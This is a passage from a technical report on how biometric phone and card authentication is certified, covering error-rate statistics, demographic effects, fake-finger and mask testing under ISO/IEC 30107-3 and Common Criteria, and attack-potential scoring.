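Repeated attempts by one person are also not independent, but they are still useful because they take less effort to collect than attempts by new volunteers. Mansfield and Wayman compare two tests that take about the same effort. In one, 200 volunteers enrol and then make three transactions on each of two later visits, for a total of 1,200. In the other, 240 volunteers make one transaction each. The 1,200 transactions are less informative than 1,200 independent ones would be, but they can easily be more informative than the 240.

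Better methods exist for estimating the uncertainty. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that promotes logging in without passwords, runs its own certification scheme for biometric components, and its *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2019) includes bootstrapping as well as the rule of three. A tester who bootstraps draws many artificial crews at random from the real one and measures how much the error rate varies among them. If the tester draws whole people instead of single comparisons, the variation reflects the differences between people. Bootstrapping does not help after an error-free test, because every artificial crew will be error-free too.

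### Stored samples and live tests

Cross-comparison is practical only with stored samples. At a minute each, 30,000 live impostor transactions would take 500 hours. The phone module therefore assumes that developers measure false matches or false accepts offline, using samples collected earlier. They can measure false non-matches or false rejects live or offline.

Offline testing also lets a tester rerun the samples at a different threshold, or inspect an image to see why a comparison failed. But the phone normally doesn't export biometric data, so the developer may have to modify it to do so. The developer then has to explain why the modification doesn't affect accuracy, for instance by showing that the modified and original versions produce the same similarity scores.

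A stored sample also leaves out part of what happens when someone uses the product. A phone that gets a blurred image may prompt its owner to try again, and people hold their finger more carefully after a rejection. Mansfield and Wayman suggest that users present themselves more carefully when the threshold is strict than when it is loose, so samples collected at one setting may not represent behaviour at another. ISO/IEC adds that a shared collection of samples may favour some of the algorithms compared on it, because the capture device affects image quality. A live test avoids these problems for rightful users but allows far fewer trials.

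According to ISO/IEC, mistakes in collecting test data can easily outnumber the system's own errors. Volunteers use the wrong finger, and staff mistype names. If one volunteer accidentally registers under two names, the algorithm will correctly match the two records, but the test will count a false match. If the test allows no errors, that mistake is enough to fail the product.

The developer therefore has a strong incentive to investigate every false match and explain it away, but much less to look for errors among the results counted as correct. ISO/IEC tries to limit this by requiring testers to set objective criteria in advance for excluding samples and to report how many they exclude. Later corrections should draw on other records, not only on the output of the algorithm under test.

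### Keeping training data out of the test

A learned component usually performs better on people whose data helped to train it. ISO/IEC therefore prohibits test crews from including anyone whose biometric characteristics the developer has used to develop or tune the system. This rules out even new photographs of those people, because the system has already been developed or tuned on other images of the same faces.

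The word "tune" also covers setting the threshold. If a developer has 30,135 impostor scores and sets the threshold just above the highest, the test will show no errors, however poor the algorithm is. The rule of three is valid only if the developer fixed the threshold before seeing those scores. In scenario and operational tests, ISO/IEC therefore wants testers to finish such adjustments before they collect data. A large stored collection makes this mistake easy, because a team can test version after version on it and keep the best one, and each such choice makes the collection a little more like training data.

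In phone certifications, the evaluator has to trust the developer that the test subjects did not also supply images for developing the system. The Common Criteria supporting document bases its requirements on the ISO/IEC testing standards. It requires the developer to report how it selected the test subjects, and gives the developer's own employees as one example of where to find them. Employees are also an obvious source of images during development, but the list of items to report does not include evidence that the two groups don't overlap. An evaluator could ask, but could not check the answer without access to the training records.

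A developer can generate any number of artificial faces that belong to nobody. Mansfield and Wayman rejected artificial samples for testing in 2002, arguing that they would favour systems that model faces or fingers in a similar way to the software that generated them. The 2021 standard repeats the warning but permits such samples if the tester justifies them and reports the results separately.

### From one comparison to several attempts

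In the Common Criteria example, the owner has enrolled an index finger and a thumb, and the phone allows five attempts, so a thief gets up to ten comparisons. If these are independent, a false match rate of 0.01% gives a false accept rate of about 0.1%.

Independence is doubtful here too, but this time assuming it probably makes the estimate too high. A stranger whose finger fails to match once will probably fail again, so the actual false accept rate may be lower than 0.1%. It can't be more than ten times the false match rate if later attempts are no more likely to match than the first. A buyer can therefore multiply a claimed false match rate by the number of comparisons to get a cautious estimate of the false accept rate.

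No such shortcut works for rightful users, partly because failed captures count as well. A false non-match rate includes only samples the system compared, whereas a false reject rate also includes attempts that produced no usable image. Suppose 2% of attempts produce no usable image and 3% of the remaining comparisons fail. A user with a single attempt is rejected 4.9% of the time (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.03). A vendor who claims the non-match rate can report 3%, and can lower it further with a stricter quality check that discards the hardest samples.

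Owners also use their phones differently. Some try a finger until the phone locks, and others enter the password after three failures. Under Common Criteria, the developer chooses one typical scenario and describes it in the security target. If the phone allows five attempts, the developer must assume that the attacker uses all five. A phone with more enrolled fingers than the scenario includes will have a higher false accept rate than the certified rate.

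BSI describes two kinds of attacker, a curious user who claims somebody else's identity a few times and a determined attacker who has many biometric characteristics to try. The German verification package does not require a limit on the number of attempts. At a false match rate of 0.01%, someone who could present 10,000 different fingers would have about a 63% chance of finding one that matched. A certified rate therefore offers little protection against the determined attacker unless the surrounding system locks the account or a guard notices.

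### How rates change with people, images and time

An error rate is an average over the particular people tested, known as the test crew. ISO/IEC recommends a crew that resembles the product's future users, and warns that uncontrolled recruitment of volunteers tends to leave out some groups, such as people with disabilities. For phones, the developer has to report how the crew divides into five age groups, its ratio of women to men and its ethnic composition. The supporting document sets no quotas and doesn't require a separate error rate for any group.

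*Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3: Demographic Effects* (2019), by Patrick Grother, Mei Ngan and Kayee Hanaoka of NIST, measured how error rates differ between demographic groups, using 189 mostly commercial algorithms and about 18 million photographs. False positive rates often differed by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false negative rates usually differed by a factor of less than 3. With good photographs, false positive rates were highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia and lowest for Eastern Europeans. However, several algorithms from Chinese developers had low false positive rates for East Asian faces, which suggests that training data affects the differences. The algorithms have improved since 2019, so the sizes of these gaps may well have changed, but a certified average error rate can't show whether a particular product has closed them.

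Cross-comparison tends to hide such differences, because most pairs in a mixed crew are people whom a face recogniser will hardly ever confuse, such as a young man and an elderly woman. Suppose a crew consists of ten equal groups, strangers from different groups never match, and strangers from the same group match 0.05% of the time. Only about a tenth of the pairs come from within a group, so the overall rate is roughly 0.005%. The phone meets a limit of 0.01%, even though a thief from the owner's group would match at five times that limit per comparison.

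A crew of this size can't reveal the problem either. If 25 of the 246 people belong to one group, they form only 300 pairs with each other. Even if none of these pairs matched and all were independent, the upper bound for that group would be 1%, 100 times the claimed rate. To support 0.01% for every group by the same method, the developer would need 246 people from each.

Image quality affects how often algorithms fail to recognise someone more than how often they match the wrong person. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka also tested lower-quality photographs from border crossings, and the algorithms more often failed to recognise people born in Africa and the Caribbean, especially older people. Phone developers must report the test conditions, such as temperature, posture and whether the test took place indoors. The results apply only to those conditions, so an indoor test does not establish how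 well face unlock works in bright sunlight.

Error rates also change over time, because people age while their stored templates stay the same. ISO/IEC calls this template ageing and says the gap between enrolment and testing should match the product's intended use, or be as long as practicable if that is unknown. Mansfield and Wayman offered a rule of thumb based on how long the body part takes to heal: two or three weeks for fingerprints, and one or two months for faces, to allow for hair growing back after a haircut. Many people keep a phone for several years, so a test on this schedule would miss most of the ageing. Some products update the template after successful unlocks to track changes in the user. The tester then has to decide how much updating to allow before measuring, and make sure that the impostor trials don't alter the templates.

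### What a certified rate promises

Suppose a company issues phones with a certified false accept rate of 0.01%, and its staff lose 10,000 of them. If a different stranger finds each phone and uses every permitted attempt with their own finger, the company should expect about one phone to unlock. The certified rate is most useful to a company like this, which is responsible for many devices and can plan around an average. The estimate still depends on the staff and the finders resembling the test crew, and the evidence for the rate may have come entirely from the manufacturer.

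The rate is a much weaker guarantee for any one owner. A phone still conforms to its certificate if its owner's fingerprint matches those of 4% of strangers, and neither the owner nor the laboratory is likely to know that it matches so many.

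## Laboratory tests with fake fingers and faces

A false accept rate measures how often strangers can unlock somebody else's phone with their own finger. Testing a phone against silicone copies of the owner's finger requires a different, much smaller test. Testers usually can't cross-compare stored samples of fakes, because many detectors use extra sensors, and ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023), the third part of ISO/IEC 30107, describes recording and replaying their combined signals as generally impractical. Somebody has to make each fake and hold it against the product, so the result also depends on that person's skill.

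Under version 1.1 of the PP-Module for phones, the laboratory does this testing only if the vendor claims PAD, so a certified phone can have a detector that the laboratory has not tested. The ISO/IEC guidance is stricter. According to nlfnorm.cz's *ČSN ISO/IEC 30107-3* (2024), the Czech edition of the same standard with its English text, any PAD in a product is part of its security functions, and the evaluator must test it.

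### Choosing the fakes

A vendor who claims PAD first states a maximum IAPAR (the share of fakes accepted as the victim) of 15% or less. The evaluator checks that the vendor's documents describe the phone as rejecting fakes, but shouldn't ask for a detailed description of how it does so. In the black-box test, the evaluator sees only whether the phone accepts the fake.

Nobody can list every possible fake, so two laboratories doing black-box testing might pick different ones and reach different verdicts on the same phone. BIO-iTC therefore publishes toolboxes for eye, face, fingerprint and vein recognition. Each toolbox is a fixed list of test items, and each item specifies a type of fake, the tools and materials, the procedure, the variants to make and how to present them.

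The evaluator has almost no choice at this stage. The sensor type determines which toolbox items apply, and if the toolbox doesn't list the phone's sensor type, the evaluator makes every fake in the toolbox. Common Criteria forbids skipping or changing an item. The laboratory normally uses the toolbox version that is current when the evaluation starts, so the requirements don't change halfway through. The security target has to cite that version, so a buyer can look up which fakes the laboratory had to use.

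ISO/IEC 30107-3 sorts attack instruments by how people make and use them:

- flat copies, such as a printed photograph or a face on a phone screen
- solid copies, such as a cast of a finger, a mask or an artificial hand with a printed vein pattern
- moving or time-based copies, such as a video of a face or a recording of a voice
- human bodies, including dead fingers, surgically altered faces, forged signatures and the finger of an unconscious owner

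The toolboxes exclude the last group, so a PAD claim under the module doesn't cover someone who presses a sleeping owner's finger to the sensor, an attack that takes less skill than any of the others. For fingerprint detectors, an annex to the ISO/IEC standard gives three species as a minimum: silicone fingers, gelatine fingers and ordinary laser prints.

### Making and presenting them

The evaluator recruits three people and can't substitute three fingers from one person. Each person enrols as the manual describes and makes at least five trial enrolments. Anyone whose finger keeps failing tries another, and drops out if they can't enrol any finger.

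For each test item, the evaluator makes nine fakes, three from each person. Common Criteria's *Biometric PAD Toolbox Overview* (2022) requires a unique identifier for each fake and enough documentation for the evaluator to make it again. If the certification body has no reporting rules of its own, BIO-iTC recommends photographs or video of the main steps for each type.

Fakes also age. Glue hardens, and attacks with a glue finger may start to fail within a few weeks. Real fingers change too. Skin is drier in winter, so evaluators shouldn't use a fake made in winter against a template enrolled in summer. A laboratory may keep fakes for later evaluations, but after five weeks it has to document how it stored them and judged their condition. It must also test some fresh fakes alongside the stored ones and discard any stored ones that do noticeably worse. Otherwise, a phone could pass because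 the laboratory's fakes had dried out.

The evaluator copies the fingers of people who are presumably willing to help, unlike most victims. ISO/IEC notes that fakes made with the victim's cooperation can be better than fakes made from a print left on a glass. This favours the attacker, which is reasonable in a security test. The person who presents the fake must not be enrolled on the phone, because the phone could detect their own fingerprint beneath the fake and unlock.

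The evaluator presents each fake ten times and applies this rule:

| Presentations so far | Matches | Result for this fake |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 or 1 | the phone passes |
| 10 | 2 | the evaluator makes ten more presentations |
| 20 | 2 | the phone passes |
| up to 20 | 3 or more | the phone fails |

The phone has to pass against all nine fakes, so passing takes between 90 and 180 presentations per test item. According to the toolbox overview, three matches mean that the IAPAR has exceeded 15%, although three in 20 is exactly 15%. In practice the limit is tighter than 15%, because no fake can match more than one time in ten in a test that the phone passes.

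Besides using the table, the evaluator has to compare the measured rates with the vendor's own claimed maximum, which may be below 15%. If the vendor claims 5%, a single match in ten presentations already exceeds it. Common Criteria also allows a fail only if the evaluator can reproduce the attack reliably, so a product shouldn't fail because of a run of lucky matches.

A phone that passes goes on to penetration testing, which lasts at most a week and allows the evaluator to depart from the toolbox's procedure. The evaluator picks the fakes that did best, or better-quality ones if none succeeded, and tries to improve how they are made and presented. The phone fails if one of these fakes reproducibly exceeds the maximum IAPAR.

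### Three error rates

The error rates required by ISO/IEC 30107-3 depend on what the laboratory can observe. If the detector outputs its own decision, the laboratory can test it separately from the matcher and must report both APCER, the share of fakes the detector misses, and BPCER, the share of genuine presentations it wrongly flags as fake.

BPCER depends heavily on what counts as a genuine presentation. A vendor might want to test only clean fingers, which would make the detector look better than it is, because detectors tend to reject people whose presentations are slightly off. ISO/IEC therefore requires the evaluator to define a genuine presentation and justify the definition.

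If the laboratory sees only whether the phone unlocks, it reports IAPAR. It can't tell whether a fake failed because the detector caught it or because it was a poor copy. The PP-Module takes this approach. The distinction matters little to a phone's owner, because either failure keeps a thief out.

But a low IAPAR can also come from an overly strict matcher. ISO/IEC gives the example of a system whose threshold is so high that no fake succeeds, but which rejects 65% of rightful users. At a lower threshold, it rejects only 1% of them, but 41% of fakes succeed. To show this trade-off, the 2023 edition of the standard added the relative impostor attack presentation accept rate (RIAPAR), which is the sum of the IAPAR and the false reject rate. In the example, it is 65% at the first threshold and 42% at the second.

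The sum is a crude measure because it counts letting in an intruder and rejecting the owner as equally bad. By this measure, the threshold that lets in 41% of fakes is the better one here. The sum is mainly useful for stopping a vendor from quoting the IAPAR alone. The PP-Module addresses the same problem with a separate 5% limit on false rejects.

### Why the worst species counts

ISO/IEC illustrates the danger of pooling results across species with two imaginary systems, each tested with 100 presentations of each of ten species. System 1 detects every fake of nine species and none of the tenth, so it detects 90% overall. System 2 detects 85% of the fakes of each species, so it detects 85% overall. System 1 has the higher overall rate, but an attacker who learns about the tenth species can defeat it every time.

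The standard therefore lets a laboratory summarise a detector by its highest APCER among the species within a given attack potential (the score for how much effort an attack takes). This figure is 100% for System 1 and 15% for System 2. Under the standard, a laboratory may not average APCER and BPCER into one number, but it may report one rate at a fixed value of the other, such as the BPCER at the threshold where the APCER is 5%.

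Judging a detector by its worst species assumes a well-informed attacker. Someone who picks a fake at random, or picks the easiest one to make, will usually succeed less often than the highest rate. System 1 would even be the better choice if something else, such as a guard, prevented attackers from using the tenth species. But an attacker may also have a species that the laboratory never tried. The highest measured rate is therefore only a minimum for how weak the detector is, and ISO/IEC warns that the results provide no information about untested attacks.

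### How much ten presentations can show

If a phone rejects a fake in all ten presentations, the 95% upper bound on the fake's true success rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 26%, so the fake may still work about one time in four. The rule of three would give 30%, but it is a poor approximation for so few trials. After 150 presentations without a match, the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/150), or about 2%. Under the toolbox rule, the phone also passes if the fake matches once in ten presentations, and the upper bound is then about 39%.

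The nine fakes for one test item provide more evidence together: if none of their 90 presentations produces a match, the upper bound is 3.3%, provided that all nine are equally good and the presentations are independent. They are unlikely to be equally good, because two fakes made to the same recipe can differ considerably. An evaluator who presents one bad cast 150 times therefore learns very little about the next cast. The number of fakes and the number of people they copy matter as well as the number of presentations, just as the number of volunteers matters in a recognition test.

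The strictness of the rule also depends on how much the fakes vary. The table below assumes independent presentations and nine fakes with the same true success rate.

| True success rate of each fake | Chance that the phone passes against one fake | Chance that it passes against all nine |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 99.6% | 97% |
| 5% | 96% | 68% |
| 10% | 80% | 14% |
| 15% | 60% | 1% |
| 50% | 1% | almost zero |

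A phone whose true IAPAR is at the 15% limit will almost certainly fail if all the fakes work equally often. Even at 5%, it fails about a third of the time, and a toolbox contains many items. But if one of the nine fakes works 15% of the time and the other eight never work, the phone passes 60% of the time. The rule reliably catches fakes that usually work. Estimating a small rate takes a very large number of presentations, but ISO/IEC notes that finding out whether an attack reproducibly succeeds does not.

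A fake with a low success rate can still be useful to a thief. The toolbox rule can allow a fake that works on 10% of attempts. On a phone that permits five attempts, that fake would succeed about 41% of the time if the attempts were independent (1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41). The toolbox overview lets evaluators count either single attempts or complete transactions, and a 10% rate for transactions already includes the retries. Buyers therefore need to know which one a laboratory counted, just as they do with false match and false accept rates.

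The 7% limit for the higher levels in draft 2.1 of the module would need a different rule, because one match in ten presentations exceeds 7%. The laboratory would have to make at least 15 presentations before it could allow a single match.

### The dispute over metrics

BSI considers metrics "not suitable for a security certification" of the kind its 2021 profile describes, and refers readers to the introduction of ISO/IEC 30107-3 for the reasons. The main reason is that a laboratory can draw a representative sample of users but not of fakes. Thickness, moisture, temperature, age and the mixture of materials all affect how a detector responds to a fake finger, so ISO/IEC estimates that one could easily define tens of thousands of kinds of fake finger with current materials. A proper statistical analysis would take hundreds of thousands of presentations, and its results wouldn't apply to new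 materials.

The rate also depends on the tester, since someone with more practice may get the same silicone finger accepted far more often. ISO/IEC therefore doesn't expect laboratories to reproduce each other's figures. It concludes that an APCER above zero proves only that the type of fake tested can succeed.

Finally, attackers choose what to present and can practise beforehand. The edition on nlfnorm.cz describes a "golden fake", a single instrument that reproducibly defeats a product that did well in the earlier tests. In a security evaluation, a product fails if even one such attack is within the agreed attack potential, however many other fakes it rejected.

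These are good reasons not to read an APCER as an attacker's odds of success. They apply less well to BSI's own profile, which assumes that the attacker uses only the fakes in the evaluation, so a laboratory could report an error rate for those. A better defence of BSI's position is that buyers misread numbers. BSI complains that people often quote impressive error rates without important context, and a certificate with "APCER 1%" on it would encourage this.

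BIO-iTC has practical reasons for using a pass rate. If every laboratory makes the same fakes and counts matches in the same way, vendors know what to expect and buyers can compare products. Detectors also make occasional mistakes, so a product has to be able to pass despite some.

Evaluators who work without an official error rate still have to decide how many successes in how many attempts make an attack reproducible. The strictest approach ISO/IEC describes treats a fake as successful if it gets through twice. Under that rule, the verdict depends on how many times the evaluator tries. A fake that works 2% of the time has about a 2% chance of succeeding at least twice in ten presentations, but about a 91% chance in 200. An advantage of publishing the rule is that vendors and buyers can object to it.

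ISO/IEC takes a middle position, describing a Common Criteria evaluation with two stages. The detector first has to perform well enough against a standard toolbox, and the evaluator then looks for a golden fake, meaning one that works repeatedly. ISO/IEC 19989-3, the supplement on PAD for Common Criteria, also has a clause on minimum test sizes and maximum error rates. The standard has been under periodic review since July 2025. Error rates therefore belong in the first stage, as a check that the detector basically works, and a detector that passes can still fail the second stage if the evaluator finds a repeatable attack.

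The PP-Module also applies the pass rate in the second stage, which is harder to justify. If the vendor claimed a maximum of 10% or more, a phone doesn't fail when a fake refined for a week opens it once in every ten attempts, though few owners would consider it secure against such a fake.

### FIDO certification and commercial test letters

Vendors can also have PAD tested outside Common Criteria, for example under the FIDO Alliance's certification scheme for biometric components. Like BIO-iTC, FIDO sets maximum error rates, including one for attacks with fakes. It groups fakes into three levels according to the time, expertise and equipment they take and how hard it is to obtain the victim's biometric characteristic. FIDO assumes that the attacker already knows the product and has access to it, which is sensible for a phone because a thief can buy the same model and practise on it.

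FIDO based its levels on work by BEAT, a European research project that proposed a way to rate attacks on biometric systems under Common Criteria. Nils Tekampe helped write both BEAT's proposal and FIDO's requirements, and he edited the BSI profile that rejects metrics, so the two camps know each other's arguments well. FIDO and BSI probably made different choices because their certificates have different purposes. FIDO needs a result that many companies can rely on when they accept logins from one another's devices, whereas BSI wanted to confirm that a detector performs its basic function.

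The other option is a test letter from a commercial laboratory, stating that it tested a product according to ISO/IEC 30107-3. *ISO 30107*, a reference page on the standard, describes the standard as the basis for certification by one such laboratory, iBeta. "Certification" is slightly misleading, because the standard sets requirements only for the test, not for the product. An evaluation conforms if the laboratory plans, carries out and reports it as the standard prescribes, so a detector that missed 40% of gelatine fingers could go through a conformant test.

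The pass mark therefore comes from the laboratory or its customer. Any level given in a letter is also on the laboratory's own scale, because ISO/IEC 30107-3 doesn't define graded levels for products. Two FIDO certificates issued under the same version of the requirements should mean roughly the same thing, but two letters from different laboratories may not, even if both report an APCER of 0%. One laboratory may have made ten presentations of each species, which is consistent with a true rate of up to 26%, and the other 150, which is consistent with a rate of up to 2%.

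A careful buyer would want to know several things about a letter:

- which version and settings the laboratory tested
- which species it used, and how many fakes of each
- how many people supplied the biometric characteristics
- how many presentations it made per species, and how many succeeded
- how often the product rejected genuine users at the same settings

The full test report has to cover most of this, including the number of correct and incorrect decisions for each species. But the standard allows a public summary to omit or generalise sensitive details, such as the composition of the fakes and the weaknesses found. There is good reason for this, because attackers would know what to make if a report named System 1's tenth species. Without these details, though, outsiders can't judge how hard the test was.

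Letters that report only attack results are a particular concern, because a detector that rejected everybody would have an APCER of zero. ISO/IEC requires the laboratory to measure errors on genuine users too. ID R&D, which sells face and voice recognition software, expects the addition of RIAPAR to make it harder to certify a product as secure without revealing its false rejects. That should hold for tests of complete systems, where the standard now requires RIAPAR for impostor attacks. A laboratory that tests only the detector reports BPCER instead.

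Both schemes have a narrower scope than a Common Criteria evaluation of a whole phone. FIDO certifies the biometric component, so its certificate doesn't show how well the rest of the phone protects stored templates. ISO/IEC 30107-3 explicitly excludes overall system security and vulnerability assessment, so a letter based on it alone doesn't show that anyone tried to invent a new attack.

The standard also covers only attacks at the capture device, so it excludes injection attacks. This exclusion matters most when a bank checks a new customer's face through the customer's own phone or computer, because an attacker who controls that device can feed a video straight into the software behind the camera. A product can have a perfect result for masks and printed photographs and still have no protection against injection. In October 2024 ISO/IEC opened a ballot on a separate standard for detecting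 injection attacks, which the French standards body AFNOR had proposed.

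## Searching for new attacks and rating their difficulty

Testing with a toolbox shows a laboratory how a product handles a published list of fakes, but an attacker may try something else. Vulnerability analysis (AVA_VAN), the evaluator's own search for ways to defeat the product, is meant to cover such attacks.

### How the search works

AVA_VAN has five levels. At AVA_VAN.1, the evaluator searches public sources, such as research papers and vulnerability databases, for weaknesses reported in similar products. From AVA_VAN.2 upwards, the evaluator also searches the product's design documents, and from AVA_VAN.3 the developer normally also has to supply source code. At higher levels, the search must be more systematic and the product must resist more capable attackers.

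The evaluator drops any attack that the product's intended environment makes impossible, then builds and tries those remaining that are within reach of the attacker assumed at that level. If any of these work, the product fails. The product still passes if the only attacks that work take more effort than the level covers, and the evaluator records each of them as a "residual vulnerability".

Evaluators of fingerprint products have had their own guidance since 2009. Spain's National Cryptologic Centre and researchers at the Autonomous University of Madrid wrote Common Criteria's *Characterizing Attacks to Fingerprint Verification Mechanisms* (2011), which is optional for laboratories. It covers three kinds of attack:

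- direct attacks, in which someone presents a fake made from a mould, a fingerprint image, a stored template or a print left on the sensor
- brute force, in which someone feeds large numbers of fingerprints into the feature extractor or the matcher
- hill climbing, in which someone submits artificial data, reads the similarity score, and keeps any change that raises it until the system accepts

Brute force and hill climbing bypass the sensor, so they are injection attacks. Hill climbing is another reason for a product to return only yes or no, because an attacker who can't see the score can't tell which changes helped. Attackers of AI models use similar methods.

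The list is a minimum. Under Common Criteria, evaluators are expected to add to it from current literature, because fingerprint technology changes quickly. The laboratory and the certification body decide which attacks apply to a given product.

### Points for effort

Busch (2024) defines attack potential as a measure of the capability to attack a product, given the attacker's knowledge, proficiency, resources and motivation. In practice, evaluators score five factors, which do not include motivation. The points below come from version 3.1 of the general evaluation methodology and are unchanged in the fingerprint guidance.

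| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | up to a day 0, a week 1, two weeks 2, a month 4, two months 7, rising to 19 for more than six months |
| Expertise | layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, multiple experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, multiple bespoke 9 |

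Devising an attack and repeating it can take very different amounts of effort. Common Criteria calls devising it "identification", which includes showing that it works on the product. Repeating it on a victim's device is "exploitation", which a different person might do from written instructions. Version 3.1 of the general methodology gives the whole attack a single score. The fingerprint guidance returns to an older practice of scoring each phase separately and adding the results, so it needs higher score thresholds for its difficulty ratings.

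| Effort that the easiest working attack takes | General bands, version 3.1 | Fingerprint bands | Highest level the product can meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0–9 | below 20 | none |
| Enhanced-Basic | 10–13 | 20–27 | AVA_VAN.2 |
| Moderate | 14–19 | 28–34 | AVA_VAN.3 |
| High | 20–24 | 35–42 | AVA_VAN.4 |
| Beyond High | 25 or more | above 42 | AVA_VAN.5 |

The easiest working attack decides the result. A product that resists a hundred difficult attacks still fails if one cheap attack works.

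### A printed photo and a custom mask

Suppose an evaluator attacks a phone's face unlock in two ways. The first is to print a photo of the owner from social media and hold it up to the camera. The second is to make a mask of the owner's face that also fools the phone's depth sensor. The scores below are illustrative and are based on the table and bands for fingerprint products, applied here to a face product.

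| Factor | Photo: devising | Photo: repeating | Mask: devising | Mask: repeating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | minutes, 0 | minutes, 0 | six weeks, 7 | one week, 1 |
| Expertise | layman, 0 | layman, 0 | expert, 6 | proficient, 3 |
| Knowledge of the product | public, 0 | public, 0 | public, 0 | public, 0 |
| Window of opportunity | unlimited, 0 | easy, 1 | unlimited, 0 | moderate, 4 |
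| Equipment | standard, 0 | standard, 0 | specialised, 4 | specialised, 4 |
| Subtotal | 0 | 1 | 17 | 12 |
| **Total** | | **1** | | **29** |

The attacker has unlimited opportunity while devising either attack, because anyone can buy the same model of phone and practise on a friend. To repeat the attack, they need the owner's phone and must act before the owner locks it remotely. For the mask, they also need good pictures of the owner from several angles, so the window of opportunity is only moderate.

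If the photo works, the phone fails at every level. If only the mask works, the phone can still meet AVA_VAN.3 but not AVA_VAN.4, because the mask's 29 points fall in the Moderate band.

If the mask's inventor posts the recipe online, nobody has to devise the attack again, so the score drops from 29 to about 12 and the same phone now fails at every level. Common Criteria warns that its example ratings depend strongly on the attack being unpublished, because most of the points are for devising it. A biometric product's certificate can therefore go out of date even if the product doesn't change.

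The result also depends on judgement. If another laboratory considered the mask's inventor proficient instead of expert, the total would be 26, and the phone would miss AVA_VAN.3. The result depends on the choice of bands too. Scored once under the general method, the mask takes seven weeks (7), an expert (6), a moderate window of opportunity (4) and specialised equipment (4). The total of 21 is in the High band, so the phone would meet AVA_VAN.4. A buyer can't safely compare levels between products unless the laboratories used the same rating table.

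### Fitting the scheme to biometrics

The general scheme was designed for attacks such as breaking into a server, which don't require the victim's biometric data. A biometric attacker has to obtain a copy of the victim's face or fingerprint, and none of the five factors covers this step directly. The mask example counts it under window of opportunity, while the FIDO Alliance's levels count it separately.

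ISO/IEC 19989 keeps the general methodology and adds activities for biometrics, including the search for a golden fake after the toolbox tests. The evaluator uses the effort score to decide whether such a fake is within the attacker's reach.

Success rates are harder to fit into the rating. An attack on ordinary software usually either works or doesn't, whereas a fake finger may work one time in eight. Common Criteria separates a product's error rates from an attack's success rate and efficiency, and its examples base elapsed time on one realistic attack. But the scoring table has no row for the success rate, so two fakes that take the same effort to make and present get the same score, even if one works nearly every time and the other needs more attempts than the phone allows. The evaluator has to decide separately whether the unreliable fake counts as a working attack.

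The fingerprint guidance rates the complete authentication function, so other defences, such as a limit on failed attempts, can raise the score. This is reasonable, since a thief has to get past the whole phone, but a good score may be due more to the lockout counter than to the fake detector. Anyone assessing the learned component needs ratings for that component alone.

### Fingerprint payment cards

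Some payment cards have a fingerprint sensor so the holder can approve a purchase with a finger instead of a PIN. The Joint Interpretation Library, a set of guidance shared by European smart-card evaluators, covers these cards in *Biometric Card* (2023). That document requires the cards to resist attackers with High attack potential, the standard the industry applies to payment chips. For the points that rate an attack's difficulty, it refers evaluators to the separate rating document for smart cards.

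The guidelines mainly concern which part of the card stores and processes the fingerprint data. A card contains a secure element, which is a tamper-resistant chip, and often an ordinary microcontroller. The Joint Interpretation Library covers only designs in which the secure element stores the fingerprint template and does the matching, because an ordinary microcontroller offers no guarantee of security. The microcontroller may still extract the fingerprint's features.

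The attacker in the guidelines has found or stolen a card, doesn't know the PIN and doesn't have the owner's fingerprint. From this starting point, the guidelines list attacks on almost every step from sensor to decision:

- reading the template out of the chip, or swapping it for the attacker's own
- changing the similarity score or the threshold, for example by disturbing the chip at the right moment
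- resetting the counter that limits failed attempts
- making the sensor read the print that the owner left on it
- lifting a print from the card and making a fake finger from it

In the most elaborate example, an attacker intercepts a shipment of new cards in the post and replaces the microcontroller's software. The altered software records the customer's fingerprint at enrolment and then submits it whenever anyone uses the card, so a thief who later steals the card can pay with any finger. The evaluator can leave this attack out if the bank ships its cards securely. Otherwise, they should assume that the attacker has at most a month to tamper with the cards, since a longer delay would alert the bank.

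Scores also affect which attacks the laboratory tries. An evaluator may skip an attack on the microcontroller if its theoretical rating is above 31 points, for instance because it combines physical damage to a fuse with several precisely timed faults. Even if an attack on the microcontroller succeeds, the evaluator can consider whether practical obstacles, such as the number of cards needed, are enough to dismiss it. The certification scheme then has to assess the risk of whatever was left out.

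All of this is detailed and demanding, but it mostly concerns the chip. The guidelines list the fake finger as an attack but give no recipe, example score or acceptable success rate. To avoid a debate about the strength of biometrics, the Joint Interpretation Library relies on European payment rules, which require two of three things: something the customer has, something they know and something they are. It treats a card plus a finger as equivalent to a card plus a PIN, and suggests comparing each threat with a similar one involving a PIN.

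The comparison does not hold for the fake finger, because few people write their PIN on their card, but everyone who handles a card may leave fingerprints on it. If a good fake made from such a print worked reliably, repeating the attack might take a proficient person (3), an easy window of opportunity (1) and specialised equipment (4). That is 8 points on the fingerprint table, where resistance to High attack potential requires more than 42. The smart-card table has different values, but a published recipe of this kind seems unlikely to score highly on it. The guidelines therefore give evaluators very little help with the attack specific to biometrics, although they give a lot of help with attacks on the chip.

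### What BSI removed

BSI responded to the same problem more radically, by leaving vulnerability analysis out of its fake detection profiles entirely. This omission limits their value as a precedent more than any other feature.

For its 2021 profile, BSI started from EAL 2, removed AVA_VAN.2 and added a component on fixing flaws. BSI calls the result a "purely functional evaluation", which does not cover attackers with innovative fakes, and recommends the profile only where assurance about basic functionality is enough.

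The 2010 profile for fake-finger detectors did the same, and BSI's certification report lists the same 19 assurance components. The profile defines its security problem through assumptions and organisational policies, and lists no threats. It limits "spoofed" fingers to fakes already known to defeat fingerprint systems. BSI therefore made this choice at least twice, more than a decade apart. By the second time, ISO/IEC had published a standard for this kind of evaluation.

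The removal applies to the whole product, not just to the fake detector. The 2021 profile describes one attacker who tries to change thresholds and other settings, and another who tries many fingers to get in under someone else's name. The evaluator tests the functions that should stop these attackers but doesn't have to search for ways around those functions. Such a search would be routine for a Common Criteria laboratory, since protecting a setting in software is an ordinary security problem. BSI's 2008 verification profile included one.

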